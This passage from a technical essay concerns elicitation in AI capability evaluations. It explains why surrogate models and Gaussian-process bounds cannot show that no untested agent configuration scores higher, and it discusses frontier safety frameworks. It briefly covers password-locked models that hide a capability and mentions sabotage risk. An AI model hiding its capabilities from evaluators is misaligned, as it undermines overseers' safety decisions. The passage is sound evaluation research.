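Ye and colleagues also show that sparse data can easily make a landscape look more rugged than it is. When they kept only 5% of the LLVM table, 67% of the remaining configurations looked like local optima, mostly because their better neighbours were missing. When they widened the definition of a neighbour to suit the sparser data, the figure fell to 0.06%. An evaluator with 30 tests therefore has too little data to count peaks reliably.

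### Fine-tuning recipes

None of these agent searches changed the model's weights, so the evidence on fine-tuning is more indirect. Some recipe settings, such as the learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), have a natural order, so ordinary continuous kernels suit them well. Becker and colleagues' results on numerical tuning problems and Bergstra and Bengio's finding that few settings matter both support using surrogates here, although neither comes from fine-tuning a language model.

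In the LoRA search from Li's *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, a language model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator and random search tied. Such different methods would be unlikely to tie if good recipes were rare and isolated, so many recipes probably perform about equally well once the learning rate is reasonable. A surrogate could easily model such a plateau, but it would improve little on random search.

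The fine-tuning method and the choice of datasets have no natural order, and they can change which values of the other settings work best. LoRA and full fine-tuning may need different learning rates, a dependence that CoCaBO's kernel can represent but a purely additive one can't. The share of each source in a data mixture is a number and so has an order, but adding a new dataset is more like adding an untested template. If the new data contain examples of the task, adding them could easily affect the score more than every numerical setting.

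Training can also fail abruptly, as it did for most of the random configurations of Li's image classifier. If training works at one learning rate and collapses at the next, the fitted surrogate will have a shorter lengthscale or a higher noise estimate, and its predictions will be less accurate at all the rates where training works.

It is better to use two models, one to predict the chance that training fails and one to predict the score when it succeeds. The search can then avoid likely failures without treating them as ordinary low scores. Bussemaker and colleagues face the same difficulty, which engineers call hidden constraints, with aircraft and rocket designs whose simulations fail.

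Two training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds produce different models, which adds noise that more testing can't remove. If seeds cause a standard deviation of 2 points and one pass through the test adds 3.7, a recipe's score has a total error of 4.2 points. Five passes reduce this to 2.6, but no number of passes brings it below 2. Only training the recipe again can do so, and training is usually the step that takes the most compute. A surrogate fitted to one trained model per recipe should therefore include seed variance in its noise term, even when the test is very precise.

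### A factorial experiment on one agent

A replicated factorial experiment would measure main effects much more directly than another search. The evaluator would choose six switches on one agent, such as the cache, ACON, compression, the self-evaluation gate, memory and a web tool. They would confirm that each switch works in a short pilot with event counters, then run all 64 combinations twice on the same 89 tasks, in random order.

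The repeats measure the run noise, and every combination contributes to the estimate of every effect. If one run has a noise of 3.3 points, the difference between a switch's average scores when on and off has a standard error of

2 × 3.3 / √128 = 0.6 points.

Each interaction has the same standard error if defined on the same scale. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.6 points. It would take 13 weeks at Sengupta and Wang's limit of ten full tests a week. A well-chosen half of the combinations would take half as long and still separate main effects from two-way interactions. But it would mix each three-way interaction with another three-way interaction, and HARBOR's kernel leaves out three-way interactions.

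The same data would show how much of the 81-task total comes from configuration. The evaluator would compare how often two runs of the same combination give different results on a task with how often runs of two different combinations do. If the rates are nearly equal, most of the newly passed tasks come from repeated attempts. To include fine-tuning, one switch could be a choice between two recipes, with several models trained on each so that the evaluator doesn't mistake seed differences for an effect of the recipe.

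With all 64 scores recorded, anyone could fit an additive model, HARBOR's pairwise kernel, a product kernel and a random forest to 30 of them and compare how well each predicts the other 34. They could repeat this with thousands of random selections without testing the agent again.

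## Whether a fitted surrogate can show that no configuration scores higher

To show that a model can score at least X, an evaluator needs only one configuration that scores X again when rerun, however the search found it. Unless the evaluator has tested every configuration in the space, claiming that none scores above X requires an assumption about how untested configurations relate to tested ones, and a surrogate provides that assumption.

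The lower-bound claim doesn't require smoothness in any of the four senses, but it can still be wrong. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true pass rate of 40% on the same 89 tasks, and run noise gives each score a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The highest of the 30 scores will be about 49% on average, from luck alone. Retesting the winner removes this bias. If a winner averages 44% over five fresh runs of each task, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that its true pass rate on these tasks is at least 41%. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, also recommends checking whether the model memorized the solutions, since a memorized answer doesn't show that the model can solve the task.

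### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

Developers often decide that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model poses an acceptable risk if the assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed capability levels. The claim that a model has reached none of these levels sets an upper bound on its capability, and it could be false if the search missed a much better configuration.

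OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", even though OpenAI tests with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. However, if the automated tests stay below preset levels, OpenAI's safety advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound when their whole purpose is to find an upper one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adds that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This avoids the need for an upper bound but may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

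Other developers face the same problem. Of twelve published policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists seven that include elicitation meant to avoid underestimating the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular risk reports that include the results of capability evaluations. Anthropic also expects that early arguments against the risk of sabotage by a model may rely heavily on what the model can't do.

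A search that misses a high-scoring configuration can greatly underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. In its protocol, the institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report both positive and negative results. These steps make the search more thorough and easier to repeat, but they don't show that no untested configuration would score higher.

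An upper bound is easier to defend when no user tries harder than the evaluator. Google says outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, so it sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The exception is AI research, where Google doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does, so it can also use its own progress as evidence.

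Even testing all 20,280 configurations on the menu would cover only that menu. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release. A scaffold that nobody has invented yet isn't on the menu, so no surrogate fitted to the menu can bound its score.

### The Gaussian-process confidence bound

A Gaussian process gives each configuration x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation u(x). Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, start from a standard result about how far the true score f(x) can be from the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration satisfies

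|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βu(x), where β = √(2 ln(1/δ) + 2G) + B.

This version measures scores in units of their prior standard deviation and assumes the surrogate uses the correct noise variance. G is the information gain, which is larger when there are more tests and when their scores are less correlated. B is the assumed limit on the norm of f, the fourth meaning of smoothness.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 10 points, the noise is 5.3 points, and the kernel gives every pair of configurations a correlation of 0.8. After 30 tests, the standard deviation for an untested configuration is 4.6 points and G is 10.0. With δ at 5%, β is 5.1 + B. The table shows how far the upper limit lies above the prediction under different assumptions.

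| Assumption | Upper limit minus prediction |
|---|---|
| Scores are a random draw from the Gaussian process, usual 95% interval for one configuration | 9 points |
| The same, but one limit must hold for all 20,280 configurations | 21 points |
| Norm at most 2 | 33 points |
| Norm at most 5 | 47 points |
| Norm at most 11.2 | 76 points |

If the predicted score is 45%, the upper limit is 54% in the first row and above 100% in the last. Software usually plots the first row's interval. Even if the Gaussian process is exactly right, that interval is far too narrow to support a claim about the best of 20,280 configurations.

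The tests can show that B, the limit on the function's norm, is too small if no function within that limit comes close to the observed scores, but they cannot show that B is large enough. Any function that fits the scores can be given a higher value at one untested configuration and still fit them equally well, and this change can make its norm as large as one likes.

If one configuration scores 50 points above the mean and all the others score at the mean, the score function has a norm of 11.2 under this kernel. An evaluator who sets the norm bound B at 2 therefore assumes, before running any tests, that no such peak exists. Raising B enough to allow for the peak puts the upper limit 76 points above the prediction, which excludes almost nothing.

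### When the kernel is only approximately right

Bogunovic and Krause ask what happens if the true scores don't satisfy the norm limit but stay within some distance ε of a function that does. The surrogate's predictions then have an extra error of up to

ε√t × u(x) / √λ,

where t is the number of tests and λ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes. In the example above, an ε of 5 points adds 24 points to the interval. The true score can also differ from the well-behaved function by another 5. With B at 2, the upper limit moves from 33 points above the prediction to 62.

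This correction is valid only if the evaluator knows ε. Otherwise, the usual intervals may be wrong, and a search that discards configurations with low upper limits can discard the best one. Bogunovic and Krause prove that their own elimination method always keeps a configuration whose score is fairly close to the best remaining one. The guarantee is useful for studying how errors grow over a long search but very weak with so few tests. With an ε of 5 points and a round of 30 tests, it allows a loss of about 75 points.

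They also show that a better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. In their example, the function is zero everywhere in a continuous space except at one point. Any method that samples the space will almost surely observe only zeros and miss the peak. If the set of configurations is finite, a search has some chance of finding such a peak.

### One high score among 20,280

Suppose one of the 20,280 configurations on the menu passes 90% of the tasks and all the others pass 40%. An evaluator tests 200 distinct configurations at random, which takes 20 weeks at Sengupta and Wang's limit of ten tests a week. The chance that the best one is among them is 200/20,280, or about 1%. A 95% chance of finding it would take 19,266 tests, or about 37 years.

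In the other 99% of cases, all 200 scores lie around 40% and differ only by noise. With the kernel from the previous example, the surrogate predicts about 40%, plus or minus 9 points, for every untested configuration. Fitting the surrogate's settings to the data instead could easily produce a model in which configurations don't differ at all. The interval would then shrink to plus or minus 0.7 points, giving a range of 39.3% to 40.7% for every configuration, even though one scores 90%.

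It is much easier to find some configuration in the top 5%, a group of 1,014. By the formula for random search, 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, and this requires no smoothness assumption. But the evaluator still has to identify it from 59 noisy scores, and it may score far below the best. In this example, all but one of the top 5% score 40%.

A capability that appears only when several settings are right at once is more plausible than the extreme case of a peak at exactly one configuration. Suppose the model succeeds only with template 3, a planner, the code interpreter switched on and full fine-tuning, and the other settings don't matter. Then 72 configurations work.

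| Target | Configurations | Chance with 59 random tests | Chance with 200 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated peak | 1 | 0.3% | 1% |
| The four-setting combination | 72 | 19% | 51% |
| Anything in the top 5% | 1,014 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A surrogate could speed up the search for the 72 if some of the four settings also help on their own. If they help only in combination, the surrogate has no trend to fit.

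It is reasonable to expect that a single attacker searching at random would be just as unlikely to find an isolated peak, but METR warns that a widely deployed model may have many users trying many approaches. If 100 people each ran 200 random tests, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found the peak, and that person could then publish the prompt.

Random tests support a weaker claim, an upper bound on how many configurations score higher than the best one tested. Measurement noise aside, an evaluator who draws 59 configurations at random can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the menu scores above the best of them. With 200 draws, the figure falls to 1.5%, or about 300 configurations. This bound requires no assumption about the kernel.

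### Checks on the surrogate

An evaluator can still find out whether a surrogate is badly wrong about ordinary configurations.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out configurations, compared with always predicting the mean | A surrogate that has learned nothing useful | Rare high scores |
| Share of held-out scores inside the intervals | Intervals that are too narrow in general | Large errors at a few configurations |
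| Repeated runs of the same configuration | Real differences that the surrogate treats as noise | Surprises among untested configurations |
| Tests where the surrogate predicts poor scores | Regions that the search dismissed too early | Small good areas inside a poor region |
| A separate set of random tests | Fairly common high scores, or a search no better than chance | High scores too rare for the sample to include |

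For the first check, the evaluator should know how accurate the predictions could be. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7, even a perfect surrogate explains only 65% of the variance in measured scores. The held-out scores must also not be used to design the surrogate, as they are in ReElicit's cross-validation.

Held-out error would barely reflect an isolated peak even if the evaluator could test every configuration. If a surrogate is off by 50 points on one configuration and has a typical error of 5 points on all the others, its typical error over the whole menu is 5.01 points.

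Checking interval coverage takes many held-out configurations. With 30, four or more scores fall outside correct 95% intervals about 6% of the time. If the true coverage is only 80%, this happens 88% of the time, so the check detects serious overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. The intervals have to include the noise in the held-out scores, or they will look too narrow when they aren't. Even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals leave about 1,014 of the 20,280 true scores outside, and the highest score may well be one of them.

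Repeated runs give an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the kernel. If the surrogate's fitted noise is much larger, it probably includes real differences between configurations. Running ten configurations twice gives only a rough estimate, though. A measured noise of 3.7 points would have a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6.5. METR also treats very high variance between runs as a warning sign, because it can come from crashes, ambiguous instructions or lucky guesses.

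Tests in regions where the surrogate predicts low scores are useful because an ordinary search rarely samples them. An early scoring fault or a broken tool can make a whole scaffold look bad, and the acquisition function may then never select it again. But even if ten random tests in such a region find no high scores, up to 26% of the region could still score well, at 95% confidence.

A random-search arm uses tests that could have gone to the surrogate, but these are the only tests in the table that sample the whole menu without bias. Ideally, the evaluator sets them aside until the surrogate is final, then uses them to measure its error and coverage. Configurations that the acquisition function chose are poorly suited to this because they cluster where the surrogate predicts high scores.

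The evaluator can also test the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. METR suggests using a password-locked model, which hides a capability unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* trains models of this kind to compare elicitation techniques. With less compute, the evaluator can take a table of recorded scores, add a high plateau like the 72 configurations above, and simulate the search many times. This would show how often the search finds the plateau and how often the surrogate's intervals wrongly exclude it, but the result would apply only to peaks like the one added.

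### Experts also generalize from few trials

Defenders of surrogates can reply that human experts also draw conclusions about configurations they haven't tested. An expert tries perhaps a dozen prompts and two scaffolds, fixes the obvious failures and concludes that the model can't do the task. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. That declaration also covers untested configurations, but it doesn't include a kernel, a norm or a stated probability of being wrong.

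METR divides failures into spurious ones, such as a refusal or a bug, which a small change should fix, and real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Another category covers fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others. An expert who stops after removing the spurious failures still assumes that the real ones would persist under most other configurations. METR says that it hasn't tested these categories experimentally and describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, calls current evaluation practice more an art than a science.

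Experts can be wrong about untested configurations. During Sengupta and Wang's manual tuning, for example, nobody noticed that two of the added features never worked.

The reply is a good answer to someone who trusts expert judgment and rejects surrogates on principle, but it doesn't make the upper-bound claim more reliable, because expert judgment and surrogates can share the same weakness. Experts can also read the transcripts, which a surrogate fitted to overall scores doesn't use. If an agent passes none of 89 tasks, experts can tell whether it misunderstood the chemistry or misused a tool, and only the second failure suggests that a small change would help.

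The surrogate's advantage is that its predictions are explicit enough to check. An evaluator could check experts the same way by asking them to predict the scores of 30 configurations, with 95% intervals, before anyone runs them. The evaluator could then compare the experts' error and coverage with the surrogate's.

METR proposes testing the declaration more directly by having another team try to improve the score significantly. If that team succeeds, the declaration was wrong. If it fails, the evaluator learns something about what skilled people can find in that much time, which is close to what a threat assessment needs to know, but the failure doesn't show that no configuration scores higher.
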